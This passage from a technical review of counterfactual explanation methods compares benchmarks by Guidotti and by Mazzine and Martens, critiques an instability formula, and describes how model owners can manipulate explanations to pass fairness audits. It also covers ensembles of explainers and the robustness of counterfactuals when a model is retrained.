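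Mazzine and Martens then counted only realistic counterfactuals, with exactly one category per categorical feature and numerical values inside the range of the data. CADEX's coverage fell to about 65%, and no other program exceeded 33%. Growing spheres lost 77% of its counterfactuals because it treats the column for each category as an ordinary number. Running time also depended on the input. On one dataset of machine faults, LORE took an average of 66 seconds to find a counterfactual from the common class to the rare one and 298 seconds in the other direction.

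### Guidotti's benchmark

Guidotti measured both kinds of stability in the 2022 survey. The benchmark covered four datasets (Adult, COMPAS, FICO and German Credit), with a random forest and a neural network for each, and 100 test inputs per model. It included seven explainers from existing libraries and several that Guidotti programmed, such as growing spheres, a search for the nearest record, a surrogate tree and a random search. Guidotti varied k, the number of counterfactuals requested, and averaged the results over all datasets and models, so the averages don't show whether stability differed between the forests and the networks.

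To test similar inputs, Guidotti paired each input with the closest known example that had received the same decision, and compared the two sets of counterfactuals. CEML was the most stable of the library programs and CBCE, which adapts pairs of existing cases, was the least stable. Guidotti's own programs scored similarly, and a surrogate tree limited to four levels did best. A small tree has few leaves, so similar inputs probably often land in the same leaf and get the same records.

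When run repeatedly on the same input, DiCE was the least stable of the library programs. Among Guidotti's own programs, growing spheres and the random search were the least stable, and the rest were consistently stable. Guidotti attributes this to only those two using random procedures. However, one version of the nearest-record search also searches a random sample of 100 records. It may have counted as stable because the program drew that sample only once.

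ALIBI's version of Wachter's method looked very stable, which Guidotti attributed to where the library starts its search. It starts at the input itself instead of at random points, so every run on the same input follows the same path, and searches for similar inputs start close together. The result is therefore weak evidence about the stability of Wachter's original method, which used random starts.

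Missing results bias the scores for this program, CEM and CEGP. In many cases these explainers found no counterfactual for one or both inputs in a pair. The instability formula divides by the number of counterfactuals, so it is undefined for these pairs, and an explainer that fails on the hard cases is scored only on the rest.

In the other tests, of the library programs that can return several counterfactuals, only DiCE, CBCE and a brute-force search returned at least 80% of those Guidotti requested. CEGP and ALIBI's version of Wachter's method stayed closest to the original inputs, while CEM and brute force changed the fewest features. DiCE and CBCE gave the most diverse sets. Every library program except brute force needed more than a minute on average, and the methods that Guidotti programmed were generally faster.

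Guidotti also showed the explanations for one refused applicant in the German Credit data. Guidotti thought growing spheres perhaps gave the best ones, since they were small, different from one another and actionable. One was to find a co-applicant. But Guidotti warned that running the program again could produce different suggestions.

### A formula that confuses variety with instability

Guidotti's instability score for an input x and its neighbour x̄, with sets of counterfactuals C and C̄, is

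inst = 1 / (1 + d(x, x̄)) · 1 / (|C| · |C̄|) · Σ Σ d(c, c̄)

The double sum pairs every counterfactual c in one set with every c̄ in the other, so the formula gives the average distance between the sets, reduced a little when the inputs are farther apart. Lower scores mean more stability. For repeated runs, Guidotti sets x̄ = x, which makes the first factor 1.

This works when each set contains one counterfactual, because two identical answers score zero, but it fails for larger sets. Suppose an explainer returns the same two counterfactuals on both runs, and they are a distance of 1 apart. The four distances are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the score is 0.5 even though the two answers are identical. For two identical sets, the formula is the same as the survey's own measure of diversity, for which a high value is good.

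The either-or rule shows how misleading this can be. The applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 has two equally close counterfactuals, (35, 10) and (30, 8), which are 0.5 apart. An explainer that always returns both scores (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.25. An explainer that returns one of them at random, with equal probability, gives matching answers half the time and answers 0.5 apart the other half, so its average score is also 0.25. The formula gives both explainers the same score, even though the applicant is much better served by getting both options every time.

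A better measure would match each counterfactual with the closest one in the other set and average those distances. The explainer that returns both routes would score 0, and the one that picks a route by coin toss would still score 0.25.

The flaw may help explain why DiCE came last in Guidotti's test of repeated runs but scored 100% in Mazzine and Martens's. DiCE's loss rewards diverse counterfactuals, which the formula penalises. Mazzine and Martens compared only the first counterfactual from each run, so diversity could not affect their score. They may also have fixed DiCE's seed when Guidotti did not. CBCE, the least stable program on nearby inputs, was also one of the most diverse.

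Not all of Guidotti's rankings fit the printed formula, though. The surrogate tree and the nearest-record search on a random sample gave the most diverse sets among the programs Guidotti wrote. Under the formula, the surrogate tree should therefore have ranked as less stable than growing spheres for large sets, but Guidotti reports the opposite. The calculation behind the charts may differ from the printed formula. Either way, DiCE's last place is weak evidence that its answers change much from run to run.

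### Manipulating explanations through small changes to the input

A model's owner can exploit nearby-input instability on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks that looked fair to an auditor but gave one group much easier advice after a tiny change to its records. In one of their examples, the owner changes a man's age by half a year before running the explainer, and the explainer then finds a much cheaper route to a loan. (Guidotti's survey describes the change as one to the reference data, but Slack and colleagues altered the person's own record.)

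The attack targets explainers that climb towards a counterfactual in small steps. Such a search can end at different low points of the loss when it starts from x and when it starts from x + δ, where δ is a small fixed change to the features. The owner trains the network in two stages:

- The owner chooses δ and the network's weights together, so that the network is accurate, δ is small, and members of the favoured group get the good decision once δ is added.
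- With δ fixed, the owner adjusts the weights so that searches from the original records are about equally costly for both groups, while searches from the favoured group's altered records end close by.

The auditor, who runs the explainer on the original records, sees equal treatment. The owner adds δ for the people it wants to help.

Slack and colleagues tested this with a network that uses the Communities and Crime dataset to predict whether a US community has a high rate of violent crime. The protected group was predominantly black communities. With Wachter's method, the average distance to a low-risk prediction was 35.68 for these communities and 35.31 for the others. After the owner added δ, the distance for the other communities fell to 1.76, about a twentieth of the original distance. With DiCE, it fell from 42.63 to 9.57. The network's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an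 ordinary network.

On German Credit, with seven numerical features instead of 99, the reductions were only about twofold. The changes weren't always tiny either. In one test on this dataset, δ added up to 2.5 standard deviations over the seven features, an average of more than a third per feature.

Slack and colleagues measured the 1.76 from the original record, not the altered one. So, on average, these communities had a counterfactual at that distance that the search from the original record missed. An exact search would have found one at least as close, so the auditor would have seen the gap between the groups. This is a practical reason to prefer the exact methods for tree ensembles when the owner has an incentive to cheat.

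The weakness comes from the type of search, not the type of access to the model. Slack and colleagues' definition covers programs that minimise the loss by querying the model, so ALIBI's estimated gradients don't protect an auditor. It excludes MACE, which reads the model's full structure, and FACE, which only queries it, because neither minimises the loss in small steps.

Changing the starting point weakened the attack. On Communities and Crime, they retrained the manipulated network against each new way of starting Wachter's search:

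| Where the search starts | Cost reduction from adding δ | Accuracy of the manipulated network |
|---|---|---|
| At the input | 20.1 times | 80.9% |
| At the average of the inputs with the good decision | 16.9 times | 81.4% |
| At a random point | 4.3 times | 80.2% |
| At the input plus random noise | 1.2 times | 75.3% |

The drop to 75.3% accuracy was in the manipulator's network. An honest bank would train its model as usual and lose no accuracy, although Slack and colleagues describe the drop as a drawback of adding noise.

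Random noise makes repeat runs differ, however. ALIBI's version of Wachter's method scored well on stability because it starts its search at x, but starting there also leaves it open to this attack. An auditor can get most of the stability and most of the protection by using many noisy starts and keeping the closest result, or by choosing a seed only after the bank has handed over its final model. The seed makes the audit repeatable, and the bank can't train its model against a starting point it doesn't know.

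The attack also grew weaker as Slack and colleagues cut the number of features in the search from 99 to 59, with little effect on accuracy. A network with a quarter of the parameters was harder to manipulate too, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. They tested only neural networks and assumed that the owner knows which explainer the auditor uses. They consider that realistic because public agencies often publish their testing methods.

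### Whether similar people can always get similar advice

A strict version of nearby-input stability requires a constant k such that, for any two similar inputs x₁ and x₂ with the same decision, their counterfactuals c₁ and c₂ satisfy

d(c₁, c₂) ≤ k · d(x₁, x₂)

Jiang and colleagues report a result by Leofante and Potyka that traditional explainers may be unable to meet this condition in general. The either-or rule shows why. Two applicants on either side of the tie at (30, 10) get counterfactuals about 0.5 apart even if their records differ by a single pound, so k would have to grow without limit as the applicants get closer together. Better access to the model doesn't help, because the nearest counterfactual itself jumps at the tie.

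An explainer can avoid the jump by always recommending the same route, but that route may require a larger change than necessary. If it always recommends earning £35,000, someone with an income of £20,000 and a debt of £8,100 would have to earn another £15,000 a year, when repaying £100 would have been enough.

Leofante and Potyka instead return a diverse set of counterfactuals. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the sets for similar inputs always contain similar counterfactuals. In the example, both applicants in the first table would see both routes, in almost the same form. The method needs only the model's predictions. Jiang and colleagues list 35 methods for making counterfactuals robust in various senses. Only five deal with changes to the input, and three of these are query-only.

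Realistic counterfactuals also seem to vary less between similar inputs. Jiang and colleagues attribute this finding to Artelt and colleagues, who also derived upper bounds on the variation for linear classifiers with random noise in the input. Guidotti found that CBCE was the least stable method on nearby inputs, even though it builds on real cases. This appears to contradict the finding, but the formula's penalty for diverse sets may explain his result. Guidotti and Ruggieri list stability among the properties that their *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* is meant to provide.

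Giving similar people similar advice is also different from giving them advice that is equally hard to follow. Jiang and colleagues point out that stability across nearby inputs does not limit the cost of following a counterfactual, while fairness requires similar people to face similar costs. The applicants in the first table get different advice at almost the same cost, 0.23 and 0.225.

An exact search guarantees this kind of fairness if every feature can change. Let D(x) be the distance from x to its nearest counterfactual. The counterfactual nearest to x₂ would also work for x₁, and it is at most d(x₁, x₂) + D(x₂) away from x₁. The same holds with x₁ and x₂ swapped, so D(x₁) and D(x₂) differ by at most the distance between the two people. A search that can stop at a poor local minimum has no such guarantee, as the attack by Slack and colleagues demonstrated.

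Whether applicants would mind an explanation that switches between two equally easy routes is an open question. Jiang and colleagues found no user experiments on unstable counterfactuals in the studies they reviewed.

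## Combining several explainers into one

No explainer in the benchmarks by Guidotti or by Mazzine and Martens was best on every measure. Running several on the same input usually gives different answers. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, notes that even very similar methods can return very different counterfactuals. Pirie, in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, describes a study by Brughmans and colleagues that ran 12 methods on 40 datasets and found significant disagreement among the methods. A company could exploit this disagreement by running many methods and showing customers whichever explanation hides a bias.

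An ensemble of explainers runs several base explainers on the same input, pools their counterfactuals and picks from them by a fixed rule. The idea comes from ensembles of classifiers, such as random forests. The explainers all explain one model, whereas *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) deals with several models that disagree about the same person.

### The algorithm

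In *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers*, Guidotti and Ruggieri present an algorithm called ECE. It takes the same inputs as a single explainer (x, b, X, A and k) plus a list E of base explainers, and works as follows:

1. Start with an empty pool C.
2. Take the next base explainer from E and draw a random sample X′ of the known examples for it, without replacement.
3. Draw a random subset A′ of the features that the person can change.
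4. Run the explainer on x, b, X′ and A′, and add its counterfactuals to C.
5. After the last explainer has run, select at most k counterfactuals from C and return them.

The random samples make the members' answers differ. For the loan applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, a member that may change only income must suggest an income of at least 40, and one that may change only debt must suggest a debt of 5 or less.

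Each member is a brute-force search over binned values, a surrogate decision tree, or a version of growing spheres that samples from a Gaussian-based distribution instead of a uniform one. In the experiments, E contained ten members chosen uniformly at random from these three kinds. If the choices are independent, about one list in 19 lacks at least one kind. The brute-force members used ten bins and changed only one feature at a time, so unlike the other two kinds, they could never find (32, 6), which changes both features.

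Guidotti and Ruggieri mislabel non-actionable features as "actionable". They list age, education, marital status, relationship, race, sex and native country for the Adult census data, and age, sex and race for the COMPAS bail data. Guidotti's survey classifies these features as non-actionable, and the paper's own table of datasets agrees. Adult has 12 features, seven of them on the list, and the table gives five as actionable. The counts for the other three tabular datasets follow the same pattern. The formal definition contains a similar slip, since it defines a counterfactual as actionable when it agrees with x on the features in A. Anyone who programs ECE from the text should treat the listed features as fixed, or it may advise a refused applicant to change race.

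### Choosing from the pool

The selection rule looks for the set S of at most k candidates that has the highest value of

|N(S)| − λ · Σ d(c, x)

N(S) is the set of pooled candidates that are among the h nearest neighbours of some member of S, and |N(S)| is its size. The first term rewards a selection that represents many of the pooled candidates. The second term adds up the distances from x to the members of S, which penalises advice that requires large changes.

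Suppose the members have returned five candidates for the loan applicant. The table uses the mixed distance, with median absolute deviations of 10 for income and 4 for debt. Here h is 2, and each candidate counts as its own nearest neighbour, so it covers itself and one other candidate.

| Candidate | Income | Debt | Distance from the applicant | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 0.50 | 1 and 2 |
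| 2 | 41 | 10 | 0.55 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 6 | 0.60 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 | 0.625 | 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 30 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 and 5 |

With k = 2 and λ = 1, the two nearest candidates, 1 and 2, cover only each other and score 2 − 1.05 = 0.95. Candidates 1 and 3 cover four candidates and score 4 − 1.10 = 2.90, the highest score of any pair. The applicant's two options are then to earn £40,000, or to earn £32,000 and cut the debt to £6,000. With k = 3, the best set adds candidate 4, which only cuts the debt, and scores 5 − 1.725 = 3.275.

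The weight λ also determines how many counterfactuals the rule returns. At λ = 2, adding a third would lower the objective, so the rule returns two even if the applicant asked for three. Above about 3.3 it returns only candidate 1, and above 4 the best choice is the empty set, although the pool contains five valid counterfactuals. A suitable λ depends on the scale of the distances.

The rule measures variety by counting neighbours, so near-copies can raise a set's score without adding variety. Suppose the pool also contained two candidates with incomes of 40.1 and 41.1 and the old debt. Candidate 1 would then cover itself and the 40.1 candidate, and candidate 2 would cover itself and the 41.1 candidate. Together they would cover four candidates and score 4 − 1.05 = 2.95, which beats 2.90. The applicant's two options would then be to earn £40,000 or £41,000. A larger h makes this less likely,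 because both candidates would cover many of the same neighbours.

Checking every possible set takes too long for a large pool, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten candidates from a hundred. ECE instead uses a greedy algorithm, which adds one candidate at a time and may miss the best set.

### Why the ensemble is still model-agnostic

Guidotti and Ruggieri state that ECE is model-agnostic if all its base explainers are. The argument has three premises:

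1. Each member learns about the model b only by querying it.
2. Sampling uses the known examples, the list of changeable features and random numbers, but nothing from b.
3. Pooling and selection use only the members' outputs, the input x and a distance. If the program also filters out invalid candidates, it needs one more query for each.

Therefore everything the ensemble learns about b comes from queries, which is what oracle-only access means.

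Like any other query-only explainer, ECE returns the same counterfactuals for the bank's formula and for the small neural network that computes the same scores, if both runs use the same random numbers. This also holds for the surrogate-tree member, because it uses the splits of a tree it trained itself.

The third premise is easy to break by accident. If the selection rule uses the network's gradients to estimate how far each candidate lies past the decision boundary, the whole ensemble becomes model-specific, even if every explainer in it only queries the network.

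### What one gradient-based member changes

The same reasoning holds for any mixture of explainers. The ensemble needs every kind of access and data that any member needs, and it can explain only the models that every member can explain. The table applies this rule to some of the methods already described.

| Members | What the ensemble needs | Models it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Growing spheres and brute force | Decisions and known examples | Any |
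| Growing spheres and FACE | Decisions, scores and the full set of records | Any that return scores |
| Growing spheres and Wachter's search with Adam | Decisions, scores and gradients | Differentiable |
| Wachter's search with Adam and FOCUS | Gradients and the structure of the trees | None |

The last ensemble can't run on any model, because Adam needs a differentiable model and FOCUS needs an ensemble of decision trees. The bank can't use the third ensemble on its rented model because one member needs gradients, although growing spheres alone would work there.

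When a gradient-based explainer can't run on a model, the ensemble can skip it. The ensemble then runs on more models, but an applicant judged by a neural network and one judged by a random forest get advice from different sets of explainers. The program could instead estimate the gradient by querying the model, but this needs the model's scores, not just its predicted classes, and the estimate is often zero on decision trees. The gradient-based explainer could also search on a surrogate network trained on the model's answers, as EMAP does. This would keep the ensemble model-agnostic, but the program would have to check that explainer's results on the original model.

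An ensemble's query count is the sum of its members' counts. In the earlier runs for the loan applicant, brute force took 14 queries and growing spheres took 302, so an ensemble of the two takes 316. ECE's selection step adds none, because it uses only distances. Reusing answers across members, such as the model's decisions on the known examples, can save a few queries. Running the members in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the bill if the model's owner charges per query.

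### Images and time series

The three kinds of base explainer change features one by one or in small groups, which suits tables better than photographs. Guidotti and Ruggieri extend ECE to images and time series with an encoder, which turns an input into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an input. They mostly use an autoencoder, a neural network trained to do both. The explainers search among codes and treat

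b′(u) = b(decoder(u))

as the model. To query b′ on a code u, the program decodes u into an image and sends the image to the real model. The encoder and decoder never look inside b, so the ensemble stays model-agnostic.

Searching an autoencoder's code gives up control over which features change. Suppose an autoencoder has learned that older applicants tend to earn more, and it represents each applicant by one number u, which it decodes as an income of 20 + 10u (in thousands of pounds) and an age of 25 + 5u. A 30-year-old who earns £30,000 has u = 1. The only code with an income of £40,000 is u = 2, which also makes the applicant 35. No choice of A, the set of features allowed to change, can prevent this, because the search changes only u. Guidotti and Ruggieri therefore let ECE change every number in the code and give up on actionability for these inputs. Other encoders need not have this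 problem. Guidotti and Ruggieri also tested one that leaves the image unchanged, so each number in the code is a pixel that ECE could hold fixed.

Autoencoders also rebuild their inputs imperfectly, which can change the model's decision before the search begins. If the applicant earns £39,900 and the decoder returns £40,100, the bank's model approves the rebuilt version, and the search starts on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Querying the model on the original input as well would reveal the error.

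Guidotti and Ruggieri tested ECE on two image datasets (handwritten digits and clothing) and three time series datasets. On images, the three ALIBI explainers (CEM, CEGP and the library's version of Wachter's method) each returned a single counterfactual, while ECE returned several and had the best diversity. Wachter's method produced the most realistic images, and the ECE variants ranked in the middle. The autoencoder made ECE slower. Results on time series were similar.

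### The 2021 experiments on tables

Guidotti and Ruggieri compared ECE on tabular data with the seven existing programs from Guidotti's benchmark, using the same four datasets and kinds of model. They varied k, the number of counterfactuals they requested.

ECE returned at least 80% of the counterfactuals requested. Only ECE, brute force and CBCE returned a notable share of actionable ones. Among the programs that return several counterfactuals, ECE's were the most similar to real records, on a par with CBCE's. Brute force's counterfactuals were closer to the original input than ECE's but less varied. ECE did slightly worse than DiCE, CBCE, brute force and CEML on discriminative power, which measures how well a simple classifier can learn the model's boundary near the original input from the counterfactuals alone. ECE and brute force each took less than a minute on average.

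Guidotti and Ruggieri then ranked the programs in every combination of dataset, model, measure and k. ECE had the best average rank, and the difference was statistically significant. The ranking favours programs that return several counterfactuals. One of the ten measures is the share of requested counterfactuals returned, and two are versions of diversity, which is zero for any program that returns one answer. CEML and the ALIBI explainers were therefore bound to do badly on three of the ten, however good their single answer was. The test also counts results for different values of k as separate evidence, although they come from the same inputs and models. ECE did well on many measures, but brute force might be better for an applicant who wants one short suggestion.

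### Selecting a single answer

Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, argue that a long list of explanations leaves people with too much choice. Their ensemble returns one counterfactual. It pools the results of nine existing methods, typically 80 to 90 candidates, and discards those that are invalid or change a fixed feature. It then scores the rest on three criteria:

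- proximity, the distance from x
- feasibility, the average distance to the nearest training records
- discriminative power, here the share of those records that the model puts in the same class as the counterfactual

Next, the program removes every dominated candidate, meaning one for which another candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front. Finally, the program constructs an ideal point from the best value on each criterion among these candidates, and returns the candidate closest to it.

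The five loan candidates show how this works with two criteria, the distance from the applicant and the distance from the nearest approved record. Suppose that record has an income of 35 and a debt of 6. Candidate 1 (income 40) scores 0.50 and 0.75, and candidate 3 (income 32, debt 6) scores 0.60 and 0.15. Candidate 1 dominates candidate 2, and candidate 3 dominates 4 and 5. The ideal point combines the lowest score on each criterion, (0.50, 0.15). Candidate 3 is 0.10 away from it and candidate 1 is 0.60 away, so the program returns candidate 3.

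In an example from the Adult data, the nine methods returned 82 counterfactuals for a 24-year-old self-employed man. Five were invalid and 18 changed his race, sex or native country. Of the other 59, 13 were on the Pareto front. The program selected one that raised his capital gains from 0 to $17,327 and changed nothing else. Stępka and colleagues write that this moves his predicted income from above $50,000 to below it, but they probably reversed the direction. The change counts as actionable only because capital gains were not on the list of fixed features, though few 24-year-olds could make it.

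Without the validity check, the program's final choice was valid for only 24% to 54% of inputs, depending on the dataset, even though an average of 17% of the pooled candidates were invalid. This is probably because many failed counterfactuals stopped just short of the boundary, so they are very close to x and score well on proximity. The check removes them with one query per candidate.

### Which members needed more than queries

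Stępka and colleagues ran all nine methods on neural networks, which have gradients, so they did not need to check which methods work without them. Under the union rule, an ensemble needs gradients if any of its methods does, so a bank renting a model without access to its gradients could use the same ensemble only if all nine methods work without them.

| Member | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|
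| Growing spheres | Decisions |
| FACE | Decisions and scores |
| FIMAP | Answers for training a surrogate network |
| CEM and CFProto (another name for CEGP) | Scores, or gradients if available |
| DiCE | Gradients in its original mode, queries in the others |
| CADEX | Gradients |
| Wachter's method, with Adam | Gradients |
| ActionableRecourse, the integer program of Ustun and colleagues | The coefficients of a linear model |

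CADEX and the gradient version of Wachter's method make the full ensemble model-specific. ActionableRecourse can't read coefficients from a neural network, so it needs a linear approximation there, and it found no valid counterfactual on FICO. The ensemble still ran because the program pooled whatever the other members returned. The checks and the selection only need to query the model, so a bank could remove the gradient-based members and keep the rest of the method.

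It is hard to tell how much each method contributed. Stępka and colleagues report how many candidates from each method survived each step, but their counts for German Credit before the Pareto step are identical to those for FICO. They also report an average of 4.30 FACE candidates on the Pareto front for German Credit, which is impossible because only 0.37 passed the previous check.

### How good the selected answer is

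The three versions of this ensemble, which differ in how they measure distance to the ideal point, had the best average rank over seven measures on all four datasets. The comparison favors them because three of the measures are the program's selection criteria, and scores on two more, coverage and actionability, benefit from the filter and the size of the pool. Only sparsity and instability measure something the program does not optimize.

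On sparsity, the ensemble did much worse than DiCE. The version that Stępka and colleagues preferred chose counterfactuals that changed an average of 6.06 features on German Credit, compared with 1.93 for DiCE, and 7.33 on FICO, compared with 1.88. Their tables also show DiCE always finding an actionable counterfactual on all four datasets, although they write that only their approach did so. A refused applicant who wants simple advice could reasonably prefer DiCE.

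The ensemble's counterfactuals were much more typical of the class the person wants to join. On Adult, 94% of the training records nearest to them were in that class, compared with 37% for DiCE. User studies would be needed to find out whether people value this more than a short list of changes, and Stępka and colleagues leave that for later research.

They also found that the version with the lowest rank on most datasets is equivalent to picking the candidate with the lowest sum of the three rescaled scores, with discriminative power reversed so that lower is better. Removing dominated candidates doesn't affect this choice, since a dominated candidate can never have the lowest sum. A program that returns one answer could therefore use the sum alone. The Pareto front is more useful for showing a person the remaining options.

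### Letting the user set the weights

In *Ensemble Counterfactual Explanations for Churn Analysis*, Tonati, Pellungrini and colleagues (2025) combine explainers for models that predict which customers are about to leave a company. They pool the results of several existing methods and rank them by a weighted sum of desired properties. A retention officer who knows the customer can change the weights to look for an offer that would persuade the customer to stay. The researchers tested the method on three public datasets and report that the ensemble gave more diverse and comprehensive insights than the individual methods.

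In the loan example, w is the weight on the distance from the applicant and 1 − w is the weight on the distance from the nearest approved record. The program recommends an income of 32 and a debt of 6 until w reaches about 0.86. Above that, it recommends an income of 40 and leaves the debt unchanged.

A fixed rule for combining explainers would stop a company from picking the explanation that suits it best, but adjustable weights give back some of that freedom. The freedom does little harm when an officer is trying to keep a customer, because both sides want an offer that works. When a bank has to justify a refusal, it should fix the weights before it sees the applicant's case.

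The follow-up study, *Counterfactual Ensembles for Interpretable Churn Prediction* (Tonati, Di Vece and colleagues, 2025), also covers companies that hire an outside firm to do the analysis. The firm generates counterfactuals from synthetic records that resemble the real customers, so the real records stay private. This addresses a drawback of pooling that is unrelated to gradients. Under the union rule, the whole ensemble requires the customer records if any one member does. The study reports that the ensemble improved the consistency and usefulness of the explanations on both real and synthetic data.

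### Does combining explainers make them more stable?

Guidotti and Ruggieri argue that ECE should be stable because an ensemble of explainers, like an ensemble of classifiers, has a smaller variance than its members. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble approaches for Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, repeat the claim for models that classify networks such as molecules, but they did not test it.

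For classifiers, the gain comes from averaging. If n models make independent errors with variance σ², the average of their scores has variance σ²/n. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, it is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Ten independent models cut the variance by 90%, and ten with a correlation of 0.5 cut it by 45%.

ECE returns some of its members' own counterfactuals instead of averaging them, because the model may refuse the average. Under the either-or rule, which accepts an income of at least £35,000 or a debt of at most £8,000, one member might suggest an income of £35,000 with a debt of £10,000, and another an income of £30,000 with a debt of £8,000. The bank would refuse their average, an income of £32,500 with a debt of £9,000. Averaging is safe only when every point between two approved inputs is also approved, as with the straight-line formula. Categories such as "owner" and "tenant"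 also have no average. Averaging works better for feature attributions, explanations that give each feature a number for its influence on the decision. Pirie combined several of these and found that a plain mean and a weighted mean reflected the model most faithfully.

Pooling can still make the answer more stable, mainly when the ensemble can return several counterfactuals. Under the either-or rule, a single run of growing spheres gives the loan applicant one of the two equally short routes roughly at random. If ten members each do this, the pool contains both routes in 99.8% of runs. With k = 2, a selection rule that rewards variety will then usually return both, so the applicant gets nearly the same advice every time. With k = 1, it must pick one, and tiny differences between the random points decide which.

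ECE's random sampling of features works against this. Suppose the only short route to approval changes two particular features out of 22, and each of the ten members may change a random half of the 22. Each member has a 24% chance of being able to change both, so in about 7% of runs no member can find the route. If the route needs three particular features, that happens in 32% of runs.

A rule closer to averaging is to choose the candidate with the smallest total distance to the others. Among the five loan candidates, that is (32, 6). One odd result rarely changes the choice, and the answer is always a real candidate that the program can check. Pirie tested something similar with EnsembleMCF, which pools DiCE, NICE, Wachter's method and a fourth explainer, DisCERN. It ranks candidates by proximity, sparsity and how much they disagree with one another about the size and direction of each change.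 Over five datasets, it gave the best agreement without losing proximity or sparsity. But agreement between explainers at one input doesn't guarantee that two similar people get similar advice.

The published results for ECE don't show a gain in stability. On nearby inputs, it was slightly worse than brute force and slightly better than DiCE. The brute-force search came from another library but resembles one of ECE's three kinds of member, so a combination that reduced variance should have beaten it. These results are weak evidence either way, because the instability formula gives varied answers a worse score and ECE selects for variety. Guidotti and Ruggieri did not report how much ECE's answers change when it runs twice on the same input. The most informative test would compare ECE with its own members. They studied the effect of each component before setting ECE's parameters, but did not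 publish that study.

Stępka and colleagues come closer to a test because they also picked a candidate from their pool at random, which shows what pooling does without a good selection rule. Their instability score, where lower is better, is the distance between one person's counterfactual and that of the most similar person in the data, so variety within a set doesn't affect it.

| Dataset | Random pick from the pool | Multi-criteria pick | Most stable single member | Members more stable than the random pick |
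|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.61 | 3.50 | 3.60 (ActionableRecourse) | 7 of 9 |
| Adult | 1.17 | 0.63 | 0.56 (ActionableRecourse) | 5 of 9 |
| COMPAS | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.15 (FACE) | 7 of 9 |
| FICO | 2.21 | 1.89 | 1.76 (CFProto) | 4 of 8 |

Pooling alone did not make the explanations stable. On every dataset, at least half of the explainers were more stable on their own than a random pick from their pooled results. A random pick varies between explainers as well as within each one.

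The multi-criteria rule reduced instability by 14% to 54% compared with the random pick, although stability was not among its criteria. This is probably because it prefers counterfactuals close to real records. Similar people tend to have the same well-populated regions nearby, so the rule often picks counterfactuals for them in the same one. On three of the four datasets, at least one ensemble member was more stable than the rule, but those members had other faults. Only 7% of FACE's counterfactuals on COMPAS were actionable, and CFProto found a valid one for only 58% of inputs on FICO, whereas the ensemble found an actionable counterfactual for everyone.

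For graphs, too, a good selection rule seems to matter more than merging. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, compared three ways of selecting one explanation with six ways of merging several into a new one. Selection with an ideal point, which Stępka and colleagues used for tabular data, gave the best results.

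## Whether an explanation still holds after the model changes

A model-agnostic explainer still works after a bank replaces its model, because it only needs to query the model. But the new model may reject an applicant who exactly followed the explainer's earlier advice, even though that advice was correct for the old model.

Suppose the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 spends a year reaching the recommended income of 32 and debt of 6. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its model on newer customers and gets

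z = 0.09·income − 0.20·debt − 1.8

The applicant now scores 2.88 − 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.12, so the bank refuses the loan again. Growing spheres would find a point near (32.06, 5.43) instead. Growing spheres would also run if the bank switched to the forest of three stumps, but (32, 6) gets only one vote out of three in that model.

Going about 12% further in the same direction would have been enough for approval. Under the new formula, the applicant's score starts at −1.1 and rises by 0.98 on the way to (32, 6), so the approval line is 1.1/0.98 = 1.12 times as far away, at an income of 32.25 and a debt of 5.51.

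The nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so any shift of the boundary away from the applicant invalidates it. An exact search makes this worse because it removes any margin that a cruder search would have left by accident. Jiang and colleagues define robustness to model change only for sufficiently small changes. Researchers usually measure robustness by retraining the model and counting the counterfactuals that are still valid. Some retrain on different portions of the data, and others on shifted data or from new random starting weights, so scores are hard to compare across studies.

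### Bounding how far the weights may move

An explainer can protect the applicant by assuming a limit on how far retraining can move the model's weights, then finding the nearest point that every model within that limit approves.

Suppose the bank expects each of the three numbers in its original formula to change by at most 10%. The least favourable combination for the applicant is an income weight of 0.09, a debt weight of −0.22 and a constant of −2.2. If this model approves someone, so does every other model within the limit. The nearest point it approves, an income of 32.71 and a debt of 3.38, is 7.15 away from the applicant instead of 4.47, or 60% farther. The retrained formula lies within the limit and gives this point a score of 0.47, well above the approval threshold.

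ROAR, a 2021 method, uses gradients to seek counterfactuals that still hold after the model changes. At each step it finds the permitted weight change that most worsens the current candidate's result, then adjusts the candidate to improve its result under that change. Jiang and colleagues report that ROAR directly supports only linear models. For other models, it first fits a linear surrogate to the model's behaviour near the input, and the theoretical properties may not carry over. For neural networks, Jiang's group used integer programs to check every permitted weight change, which gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computation.

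If the new weights stay within the limit, the counterfactual is guaranteed to be valid. But the method needs the weights, so it is model-specific, and it can give an applicant different advice for two models that make identical decisions. The small network from earlier computes the same scores as the bank's formula, and multiplying the weights into its hidden units by ten and dividing the weights out of them by ten leaves those scores unchanged. If every weight can move by at most 0.01, the nearest safe point is 6.17 away from the applicant for the formula but 4.65 away for the rescaled network, because 0.01 is a much smaller share of weights that are ten times larger.

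Weight limits can also exclude harmless changes. Swapping the network's two hidden units changes its weights considerably without changing any of its decisions. No limit on weights applies when a bank replaces its network with a forest.

### Guarantees from a Bayesian model

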